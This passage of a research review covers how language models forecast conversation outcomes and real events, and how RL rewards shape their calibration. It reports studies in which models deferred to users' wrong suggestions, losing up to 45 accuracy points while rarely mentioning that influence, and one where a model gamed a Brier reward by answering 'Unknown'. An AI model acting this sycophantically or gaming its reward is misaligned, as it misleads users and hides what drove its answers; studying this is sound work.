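| Llama-2 70B, stated | 25.0 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama-2 70B, token | 66.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 23.1 |

Based on the paper's skill scores, a constant forecast of each dataset's average would score about 22.6. Without help, both large models did worse, even though they had read the conversations. Llama-2 70B did no better than a constant forecast of 50%. Even a wrong average improved its score, which suggests that its own estimate of how often people reach deals or insult each other was less accurate.

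Llama-2 70B's raw token probabilities were too low by an average of 49 percentage points. Recalibration corrected most of this error but still left them slightly worse than the constant forecast, so they contained little usable information about individual conversations.

Sicilia and colleagues write that large models improve on prior knowledge "by up to 9%". That figure measures GPT-4's skill against the incorrect average given in its prompt. Against the correct average, GPT-4's skill was 3.8% without recalibration and 8.5% with it.

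### Where the small models caught up

The paper reports the percentage by which each tuned model's Brier score improves on that of untuned Llama-2 70B, which stated its probabilities under the same conditions. In the table, "familiar" means new conversations from datasets used in training, so the untuned models have no familiar datasets. The last column gives results with a wrong average in the prompt and no recalibration.

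| Model | Familiar, recalibrated | New datasets, recalibrated | New datasets, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, untuned | – | −3.2 | −5.1 |
| Llama-2 7B, token | 5.3 | −1.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, token, 4× data | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, stated | −3.7 | −3.3 | −4.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, stated, 4× data | −3.2 | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| Zephyr 7B, untuned | – | −1.2 | −9.1 |
| Zephyr 7B, token | −1.6 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
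| 1B model, untuned | – | −3.3 | −4.9 |
| 1B model, token | −0.5 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

The 7B Llama with tuned token probabilities and four times the data was the clear success. On familiar datasets its Brier score was 19.6, better than recalibrated GPT-4's 20.7. On new datasets it scored 21.4, which still beat the 70B model but not GPT-4. So the small model learned something that transfers, but it lost most of its advantage when the kind of conversation changed.

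Without recalibration or the right average, the tuned model had a Brier score of 23.3, and its lead over the 70B model shrank to 0.7%. The untuned 7B model with both corrections did better on the same datasets, scoring 22.7. In this benchmark, a few hundred labelled conversations of the right kind improved forecasts more than overnight tuning on thousands of conversations of other kinds.

Tuning the token probabilities of the other two models helped much less. The 1B model came within 0.5% of a model 70 times its size on familiar datasets. On new ones, it gained almost nothing with recalibration and became much worse without it. Zephyr got worse on new datasets either way, and its deficit on the easy split without recalibration grew from 9.9% to 26.3%. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that a small model with few trainable parameters has too little capacity for the skill to generalise. That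 might explain the 1B model's result, but Zephyr is as large as the Llama model that succeeded. They did not tune Zephyr on the larger dataset, so it is unknown whether more data would have helped.

The averages also hide a sharp difference between the splits. These are the results for the 7B Llama on new datasets without correction:

| Llama-2 7B | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −10.9 | −7.5 | 1.1 |
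| Token | −12.4 | 2.2 | −3.9 |
| Token, 4× data | 8.9 | 2.9 | −6.9 |
| Stated | −10.7 | −5.9 | 2.1 |
| Stated, 4× data | −10.7 | −3.7 | 4.5 |

With more data, the tuned token probabilities went from a loss to a large gain on the easy split, but got worse on the hard one. The model had probably learned cues specific to the training conversations that misled it in court hearings and charity appeals. Stated probabilities gained up to 4.5% on the hard split but remained far behind the 70B model on the easy one.

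Part of that 4.5% did not come from tuning, since the untuned 7B model was already 1.1% ahead of the 70B model on the hard split. The two models also produced their forecasts differently. Llama-2 70B sampled its answers with some randomness, which adds noise to a forecast and worsens its expected Brier score. Sampling from the 7B model tuned on four times the data failed for technical reasons, so the researchers took its most likely answer each time, as they did for the untuned 7B model. Random sampling can't explain the whole lead, because the 7B model tuned on less data also sampled its answers and still gained 2.1%.

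The choice of reference mattered somewhat. Averaged over the new datasets without correction, the stated probabilities scored −9.7% relative to the 70B model with the exploiter, much worse than the −5.1% before tuning. The explorer reached −4.9%, even though its proposals were random, and the quantizer, whose results appear in the tables above, reached −4.5%. Teaching the model the quantizer's forecasts by ordinary supervised training instead gave −4.9%, so reinforcement learning contributed very little. On the hard split, the supervised version did slightly better, at 2.7%.

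### Forecasts that stay near the average

After fine-tuning and recalibration, the 7B Llama's stated probabilities scored 22.8 to 22.9 on both familiar and new datasets, slightly worse than the 22.6 of a constant forecast. The scores therefore showed no benefit from anything learned about individual conversations.

A likely reason is that their forecasts hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 for the tuned token probabilities. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had confined the models' answers to a narrow range. The tuned Zephyr and 1B models may even have given the same forecast every time. Without correction, both score 24.9, about what a forecaster would get by repeating the wrong average from the prompt, and their scores are also identical in every other setting. But the paper reports different average errors for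 the two models, which identical forecasts could not produce, so the matching scores could also be a copying error.

Sicilia and colleagues count falling back on the average as a form of abstention, and their models had no way to decline outright. By this standard, the fine-tuned models that stated their probabilities abstained on almost every conversation, and the study did not check whether they abstained on the right ones.

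The comparison with "models 10x their size" is with Llama-2 70B, which was not tuned. It shows that training can make up for size on this task, but not how far the same training would have improved the larger model. The study also has no human forecasts, so it is unclear whether a skill of 5% is poor or close to the best that anyone could do from half a conversation. Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a measure of human performance.

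### Underestimating conflict

In one of the paper's examples, two Wikipedia editors disagree, fairly politely, about how much detail a section needs. A personal attack followed, which GPT-4 had given a 25% chance and Llama-2 70B a 60% chance.

GPT-4's forecasts for personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate were about 11 percentage points too low on average, and Llama-2 70B's were about 6 points too low. Across all outcomes, both models' forecasts were only about 1 point too low. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this bias, since the people who rate a model's answers presumably dislike hostile ones. They didn't compare a model before and after such training, and the untuned 7B Llama chat model, which had also been trained this way, was only 0.4 points too low. Zephyr was 10.6 points too low. Tuning its token probabilities removed that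 error, but its forecasts across all outcomes were then 9 points too low.

Two of the researchers, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), later asked five newer open models whether an unfinished argument would end in a personal attack, in *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors*. They used 200 arguments from Wikipedia and 200 from Reddit, and half of each set ended in an attack. The published accuracies and F1 scores (which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of predicted attacks that were correct) imply how often each model predicted an attack. On Wikipedia, where there were 100 attacks, Mistral 7B predicted 19 and Qwen2 72B predicted 23. On Reddit, where there were also 100, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 182. Chat models can therefore predict too few attacks or too many, depending on the model and the forum.

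Sicilia and Alikhani then asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and counted anything above 5 as a yes. They hoped to reduce the bias by making the models consider their uncertainty. For Mixtral 8x22B, a larger model from the maker of Mistral 7B, predicted attacks on Wikipedia rose from 28 to 40, and average accuracy on the two forums rose from 53.5% to 58.8%, the only statistically significant improvement. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 65.3% to 61.8%. The average over all five models rose by about 1 point, to 57.5%, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

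### When the user suggests an answer

People who ask for a forecast often already have an opinion. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* tests what happens when they reveal it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani took 800 conversations from the four FortUne Dial datasets whose outcomes depend on emotions, along with 3,900 exam and logic questions. They added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer and asks for the model's thoughts. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when every suggestion was wrong or every suggestion was right.

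| Model | Conversations, wrong | Conversations, right | Exam and logic, wrong | Exam and logic, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −45 | +31 | −16 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | −39 | +42 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −38 | +29 | −7 | +30 |
| Qwen2 72B | −21 | +18 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | −20 | +30 |

Wrong suggestions from users hurt forecasts far more than they hurt answers to questions with a settled truth. The researchers suspect this is because the outcomes are uncertain, which seems plausible, since half a conversation rarely contains anything that contradicts the user. Some deference would be sensible if the user knew something the model did not, but these models deferred to users who were always wrong.

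The models also made poor use of the user's stated doubts. In some prompts, the user claimed to be only about 20% sure of being correct. On a yes-or-no question, that makes the other answer 80% likely, so a model that took the user literally would have moved away from the suggestion. Qwen2 72B still lost 17 points when such suggestions were wrong, compared with 20 points when the user claimed to be 80% sure. The two smaller models lost more than 40 points in both cases. Only 1.5% of the model explanations that the researchers examined mentioned the user's suggestion, so readers would rarely have been warned of its influence.

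The study also reports that estimates of a model's confidence became more accurate when users made suggestions. With wrong suggestions, the Brier score for predicting whether the model's forecast was correct improved by 4 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Much of this improvement may come from arithmetic. If wrong suggestions lower a model's accuracy from 60% to 20%, the Brier score from always giving the average accuracy as the model's confidence improves from 24 to 16, even though this method doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The skill scores, which remove this effect, support that reading. For recalibrated token probabilities, they stayed between −0.2% and 1.4%, however often the users were right.

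To do better, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani changed the recalibration formula. Their method, SyRoUP, lets the slope and the bias depend on what the user did:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\alpha + a_u)\,z + \beta + b_u$$

Here $z$ is the model's raw confidence on a logarithmic scale and $p$ is the recalibrated probability that its answer is correct. The corrections $a_u$ and $b_u$ take different values when the user makes no suggestion, makes one without stating a confidence, or claims to be 20% or 80% sure. For token probabilities, SyRoUP raised the skill from −0.6% to 5.0% when the users were well calibrated, meaning that their suggestions were right 20% or 80% of the time, as claimed. When suggestions were right half the time whatever the user claimed, the skill was only 0.2%, and for the model's stated confidence SyRoUP did worse than the ordinary method. SyRoUP learns how far to trust users'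 claims, so it needs users whose stated confidence tracks how often they are right. The study simulated users by adding fixed sentences to prompts, and whether real users are calibrated enough remains untested.

### Predicting how sure someone else is

In FortUne Dial, models forecast what will happen. A speaker's own view of the situation can be quite different, and a mediator or booking assistant would want to know it. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) asked models to estimate how strongly a speaker holds a belief, such as being satisfied with a deal. The conversations were negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and chats with a booking service. In the first two, the speakers rated their own satisfaction or how much they liked the other person. For the booking chats, outside raters judged the user's satisfaction. The researchers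 converted these ratings to probabilities, roughly according to where each fell among all the ratings.

The models' direct estimates were much worse than always predicting the average. After a linear correction fitted on 100 examples, the estimates explained a small part of the variation between speakers. GPT-4o did best on the booking chats, explaining 6.8% of the variation. The best result was 3.9% for the negotiations, where people have reasons to hide what they want, and 2.3% for the video calls.

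Small models improved without any tuning when each reasoned through the question ten times and the researchers averaged its estimates. Gemma 7B's average over the three datasets rose from 0.7% to 2.7%, ahead of Llama 3 70B at 1.5%. As in FortUne Dial, the large model did not get the same treatment, here because running it ten times took too long.

A harder task was to predict how wrong a speaker is about how much the other person likes them. After the video calls, each person had privately rated how much they liked the other and how much they thought the other liked them. Sicilia and Alikhani call the gap between this guess and the other person's actual feeling "false uncertainty". Models that estimated the guess and the feeling separately and subtracted them did worse than a constant forecast, even with about 800 training examples. The best method trained a single predictor on both questions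 together and explained 0.3% of the variation.

FortUne Dial has no human comparison, but the same ratings provide one for a different task. People's guesses about how much their conversation partner liked them explained 2.7% of the variation, after the same linear correction as for the models, compared with 2.3% for the best model. The people had taken part in the conversation, while the model had read less than half of an average transcript.

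## Training models on the outcomes of real events

The outcomes in FortUne Dial came from eight existing collections of conversations. News and prediction markets supply new outcomes every day on almost any subject. Since 2025, several groups have used these outcomes to train small forecasting models.

### From a resolved question to a reward

A training example consists of a question, a forecast date, the information available on that date, and the outcome. Suppose a parliament passed a budget on 24 June. Researchers can ask whether the budget will pass by the end of the month, set the forecast date to 3 June, and give the model only news published before then. The model reasons in writing and ends with a probability. A program computes the reward from this probability and the recorded outcome, usually as the negative Brier score or the log score. Since the vote is already over, the reward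 comes immediately instead of three weeks later.

Training on real events fails if the model can find out the result. Xu and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for cases where the supplied material contains later information, for example because a newspaper updated an article after a vote. Parametric leakage means that the model learned the outcome from its original training text. Researchers try to prevent it by using events from after that text ends, which requires knowing when it ends. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids both problems by training on questions that are still open when the model forecasts them. Training then has to wait until the outcomes are known, and the published experiment covers eight consecutive days.

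Any strictly proper score gives the best expected reward to an honest forecast, but the choice of score still affects what a model learns in limited training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five scores as rewards for training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The Brier reward produced the best Brier score and AUROC, while the log reward produced the best log score and the lowest ECE.

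Log rewards also need a lower limit to avoid infinite penalties. *AlphaBet* (2026) points out that a log score with this limit is no longer exactly proper. If the limit is −5, a model scores slightly better by reporting 0% for an event with a 0.5% chance than by reporting 0.5%.

### Why one outcome is a noisy signal

Each question has only one outcome, so when an event with a 70% chance happens, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward than the accurate forecast of 70%.

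Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), measured how noisy outcomes affect the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. When the reward depended on the distance from the right answer, the model was right about 75% of the time after 512 examples. Levy then replaced each right answer with a random outcome, so that 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for being close to that outcome. Trained this way, the model was right about 65% of the time, no better than a model rewarded only for its formatting.

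Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, removes some of the noise. The model answers each question several times, and the program gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of luck that all the answers share. When an unlikely event happens, every forecast in the group earns a low reward, but the best of them still has a positive advantage. Each outcome is still a noisy signal of whether the forecasts should have been higher or lower, and only a large number of questions can average out that noise.

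Dividing by $\sigma$ does harm. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The last two columns show each forecast's average advantage under a Brier reward, over many such events:

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if not | Mean subtracted | Also divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
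| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Training favors the correct forecast of 70% when only the mean is subtracted from the rewards, but 90% when they are also divided by their spread. The rewards are about three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, because overconfidence is then penalized heavily. The division shrinks these large penalties to the same scale as the small gains from overconfidence when the event happens.

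The bias has a simple form when all the forecasts are close to some value $q$. If the event happens, the Brier reward rises with the forecast at a rate of $2(1-q)$, and if not, it falls at a rate of $2q$. With a true probability of $p$, the average push on the forecast is

$$2p(1-q) - 2(1-p)q = 2(p-q)$$

which is zero when the forecast is honest. Dividing by the spread turns both rates into the same constant, so the push becomes proportional to $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. This no longer depends on the forecast, and it drives every event above 50% toward 100% and every event below 50% toward 0%. In effect, the division replaces the Brier score with the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper score.

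Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this bias and tested its effect on Qwen3-4B. The model had to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. When trained with a log reward and the division, it had an ECE of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.69. Without the division, the ECE was 0.04 and the AUROC 0.72. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without it, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. They found the same bias for a Brier reward by calculating the advantages, but did not train a model with that reward.

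### A 14B model trained on Polymarket

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) encountered this bias with a Brier reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14B reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and scheduled close and supplied news headlines from before that date. Later runs added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. Training used each question once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have let the model memorise outcomes.

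All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved. The researchers kept only questions that were originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. Otherwise, a question such as "Will X happen before 2027?" could have entered the test only because X had already happened. They also used OpenAI's o3 to look for headlines that revealed later information, and removed the affected questions.

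During training, a reply without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible Brier reward, which teaches the model to finish its answers. In the evaluation, such a reply counted as a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, which keeps formatting errors from dominating the comparison. But this more lenient rule can also make failures hard to see. If a model averaged 0.20 on its readable forecasts and gave no forecast for one question in ten, it would score 0.205 under the evaluation rule and 0.28 under the training rule.

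With standard GRPO, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but some replies switched from English to Chinese or broke down into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts an estimate of the expected reward but doesn't divide by the spread.

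The table shows the test results. The last column is the Brier score minus the square of the ECE, a rough estimate of the score after recalibration. Recalibration could improve the score somewhat further, because miscalibration is an average of squared gaps, which is never smaller than the square of the average gap (the ECE).

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Brier minus ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|
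| 14B model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.207 |
| 14B model, ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.186 |
| 14B model, GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.189 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.149 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model remains after the subtraction, so it probably came from better discrimination. The lead over o1 shrinks from 0.012 to about 0.007, which suggests that calibration accounts for a substantial part of it. Only the combined forecast was significantly better than o1. ReMax trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The published figures do not show how much of the further gain came from more data and how much from combining seven forecasts.

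The comparison has two other weaknesses. The paper describes o1 as receiving the same question text but does not mention the headlines, and o1 would have been at a disadvantage without them. And o1 dates from 2024, so beating it is little evidence of an advantage over current models. The market did far better than every model.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For each question, a model bought one "yes" share if its forecast was above the market price and one "no" share if it was below, and paid an extra cent to cover fees and slippage (having to pay more than the quoted price). The ReMax model made a profit of $52 on $433 spent, a 12% return, while o1 made $39. A forecaster can have a worse Brier score than the market and still profit, because it only has to be on the right side of the price often enough. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%,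 where the ReMax model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance.

Even the untrained model made money, which suggests that some prices were out of date. The simulation used the last quoted price and included any question with some trading. In a market with little trading, one cent may not cover the gap between that price and what a buyer would have paid, so the simulated profit is weak evidence that a real trader could have made money.

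### Beating a model seven times larger

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-32B and compared the trained model with Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters. A program wrote questions using only news from before the forecast date. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the outcomes from later news, and the researchers dropped questions it could not settle with high confidence. The training set had 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. Training used the log score as the reward and a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

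The tests used forecast dates from February 2025 onward. They consisted of 500 generated questions and 293 that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier | ECE | Brier minus ECE² | Generated: Brier | ECE | Brier minus ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.194 |
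| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.197 |

Before training, the 32B model did barely better than always forecasting 50%. Training improved both its calibration and its discrimination. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model made little difference, so the gain did not come from averaging out random variation.

However, the trained model's lead over the 235B model comes almost entirely from better calibration. The lead is 0.032 on Metaculus and 0.028 on the generated questions, but only about 0.006 and 0.003 after subtracting the squared ECE. Fitting a temperature and bias on a few hundred resolved questions might therefore have brought the larger model close to the trained one. *Future-as-Label* does not include that comparison or a trained version of the 235B model.

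The models may have learned some of the test outcomes during training (parametric leakage). The paper assumes that the events happened after the models' knowledge ended, but Qwen3 has no official cutoff date, and its developers released it in April 2025, after the test period had begun. Both model sizes share this risk, so it makes their absolute scores more doubtful than the comparison between the two sizes.

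### Fifty thousand questions from the news

Prediction markets have a limited supply of questions, and wrong reasoning still gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses generated questions with short written answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A language model wrote up to three questions for each of about 248,000 news articles. Other programs then removed unclear or unsuitable questions, leaving 52,183.

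More than 40% of the selected questions leaked the answer in their own text, and training on the unrepaired questions made the model worse at forecasting. The researchers had a language model rewrite the revealing passages and discarded any question that still contained its answer. To keep later information out of the supplied news, they searched fixed monthly archives instead of the live web and used only articles from at least a month before the outcome.

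A subtler form of leakage may remain, because each question came from an article that reported the outcome. For example, a question about who will become prime minister by 17 July is usually written only if someone took office by then. *Future-as-Label* avoids this because its questions were written before the outcomes were checked.

OpenForecaster-8B, trained from Qwen3-8B, names an answer and gives the probability that it is right. The reward combined a version of the Brier score with a point for a correct answer, because training with the Brier term alone led the model to reply "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

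The final test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the release of Qwen3, drawn from five news outlets not used in training. OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though some other large models were more accurate than OpenForecaster-8B. Training improved OpenForecaster-8B's accuracy and calibration. However, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

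The kind of question used in training also mattered. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 questions with written answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4% and clearly improved its Brier score. Training on the same number of yes-or-no questions hardly helped. But models trained only on questions with written answers did not improve on yes-or-no questions, so the researchers mixed both kinds.

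The trained model's forecasts also became somewhat more consistent with each other, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the main text reports 44% and 19% on two measures, while the detailed results show 15% and 4%. The model got worse on one check, which tests whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Violations increased by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other.

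### Learning from market prices

Levy tried to avoid the noise of single outcomes by rewarding models for matching the market price. A price of 70% does not depend on whether the event later happens. The training questions were the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, each with a short news summary. The reward was the log score that a forecast would earn on average if the price were the true probability, with a limit of −5. Higher scores are better:

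| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | – |

After training, all three small models scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Always answering 50% would score −0.69. The untrained Qwen models did much worse than that, and Claude did only slightly better. If the average market price was 10%, always answering 10% would score −0.33, about the same as the trained models. Levy does not report the average price, so it is unclear whether the small models learned to tell the questions apart or only learned that popular Polymarket questions tend to have low prices.

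According to Levy, the 7B model had no advantage because the short summaries gave every model the same limited information. A constant forecast would produce the same pattern. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

The test questions were the last 128 in the training run. The model had not seen them, but they came from the same period as the other questions. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets that the two sets were not separated in time. Levy also reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or something close to it, which is too few to explain the gap to Claude.

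Training on actual outcomes failed in this project. The models ended up giving 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to the noise, and adds in the later note that dividing by the spread weakens this result. But that division normally pushes forecasts to the extremes, so it doesn't obviously explain a collapse to 50%. Turtel and colleagues had far more questions, and their models did learn from outcomes.

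### Learning to research

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the information the model received. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which the model itself searches a collection of 18.8 million news articles, but can see only those published by the forecast date. The environment contains 1,568 Polymarket events, each with several forecast dates.

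In one study, Qwen3-30B-A3B learned to imitate the searches and forecasts of Qwen3-235B through supervised fine-tuning, without a reward. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The training events ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and the 230 test events from March to May 2026, all after the model's release in July 2025. This is the cleanest separation in time among these studies.

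Training improved the multi-outcome Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2, from 0.924 to 0.749. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes would have scored 0.771. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. The untrained model was well above the 22.9% accuracy expected from guessing, so its poor Brier score probably reflects severe overconfidence. Training probably improved both calibration and discrimination. Part of the gain may come from more research, since the model went from 1.4 to 3.7 tool calls per forecast.

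The trained model did not catch up with larger ones. With search, all 12 models in the main benchmark, including gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.70 or lower (lower is better). The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, and the market scored 0.498. On yes-or-no events, the trained model scored 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 from always predicting 50%.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used reinforcement learning to train searching as well as forecasting. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a Brier reward on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions, and report that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions. This is better described as a tie, since a larger difference in the 14B study, 0.010 on 1,265 questions, was not significant. If the scores are on the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, neither model beat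 the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

### Predicting which research idea works better

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained 8B models to read descriptions of two machine learning methods and predict which did better on a given benchmark. The 11,488 pairs come from public leaderboards, with the results removed from the descriptions. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the better method in both orders of presentation, so random guessing gets 25%.

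Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reached between 69% and 73%. Brier scores fell from about 0.25 to between 0.17 and 0.22 after training.

The paper describes this as better calibration, but for Qwen3-8B the ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with supervised fine-tuning and to between 0.16 and 0.20 with reinforcement learning. The gain in Brier score therefore came from discrimination, and recalibration could improve the score further. Llama 3.1 8B, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, improved on both measures; its ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.12. The study has no probabilities from GPT-5, so it does not show whether the small models were better calibrated than a large one.

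The main test covers the same leaderboards and years as the training data. Qwen3 may have been trained on some of the papers before fine-tuning, but this would help only if it had memorized how the two methods compared on the benchmark in question. It could also benefit from the pattern that newer methods usually win. The fine-tuned Qwen3 was right on 85% of the pairs where the newer method was better and on 70% of those where the older one was.

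On leaderboards from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, its accuracy dropped to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. The best version trained by reinforcement learning reached 49.1%. Only 52 of these pairs were entirely from 2025. Another version trained by reinforcement learning got 30 of them right, and GPT-5 got 25.

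## Training models to state confidence in their own answers

A model's own work determines whether it answers a mathematics problem correctly, whereas a forecaster usually has no control over the outcome, such as whether a parliament passes a budget. Training can therefore change both the model's answer and its confidence in it. Most reasoning models learn from a reward based only on correctness, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a confident mistake.

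*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 models of three sizes. Each model was trained on 500 examples, either multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge or prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. The tests also included related datasets that the models had not trained on. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the token for its final choice.

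| Model | Everyday knowledge: accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar safety prompts: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 67% | 0.30 | 75% | 0.23 |
| 1.7B, supervised | 69% | 0.07 | 76% | 0.12 |
| 1.7B, correctness-only reward | 74% | 0.24 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 8B, untrained | 81% | 0.17 | 84% | 0.15 |
| 8B, supervised | 81% | 0.06 | 87% | 0.07 |
| 8B, correctness-only reward | 84% | 0.15 | 86% | 0.14 |

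The untrained models were already overconfident, and they stayed overconfident after training with the correctness-only reward. Their ECE fell slightly, but mainly because they got more answers right. On the unfamiliar safety prompts, the 1.7B model's ECE was 20.22%, exactly its error rate, as it would be if the model were 100% confident in every answer.

After supervised fine-tuning, the 1.7B model was better calibrated on both tests than the 8B model without fine-tuning, though still less accurate. The same fine-tuning also improved the 8B model, which was then better calibrated and more accurate than the fine-tuned 1.7B model.

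Written reasoning may explain part of the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training. The models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before choosing, while the supervised ones chose immediately. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned replies per question from the untrained models. In 95% to almost 100% of these replies, the final choice had a token probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in a model's samples, and these samples contained hardly any doubtful choices.

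They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the token probability therefore measures how clearly that reasoning points to an option, and is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

To reduce the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues added a separate loss for the final choice. It pushes the probability of the chosen option towards 100% when the choice is right, and pushes all options towards equal probabilities when it is wrong. This lowered the 1.7B model's ECE on everyday knowledge from 0.24 to 0.16 without reducing accuracy. But the method still builds in some overconfidence, because a choice with probability $p$ of being right among $K$ options has an average target probability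 of $p + (1-p)/K$. With two options, training pushes a choice with a 70% chance of being right towards 85%.

In mathematics, rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its calibration worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error above 0.3 in every untrained model it tested, and the models' confidence rose further during training.

### A reward for accuracy and calibration

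Damani and colleagues train models to write an answer and a stated probability $q$ that the answer is right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier score from the correctness reward. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

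$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

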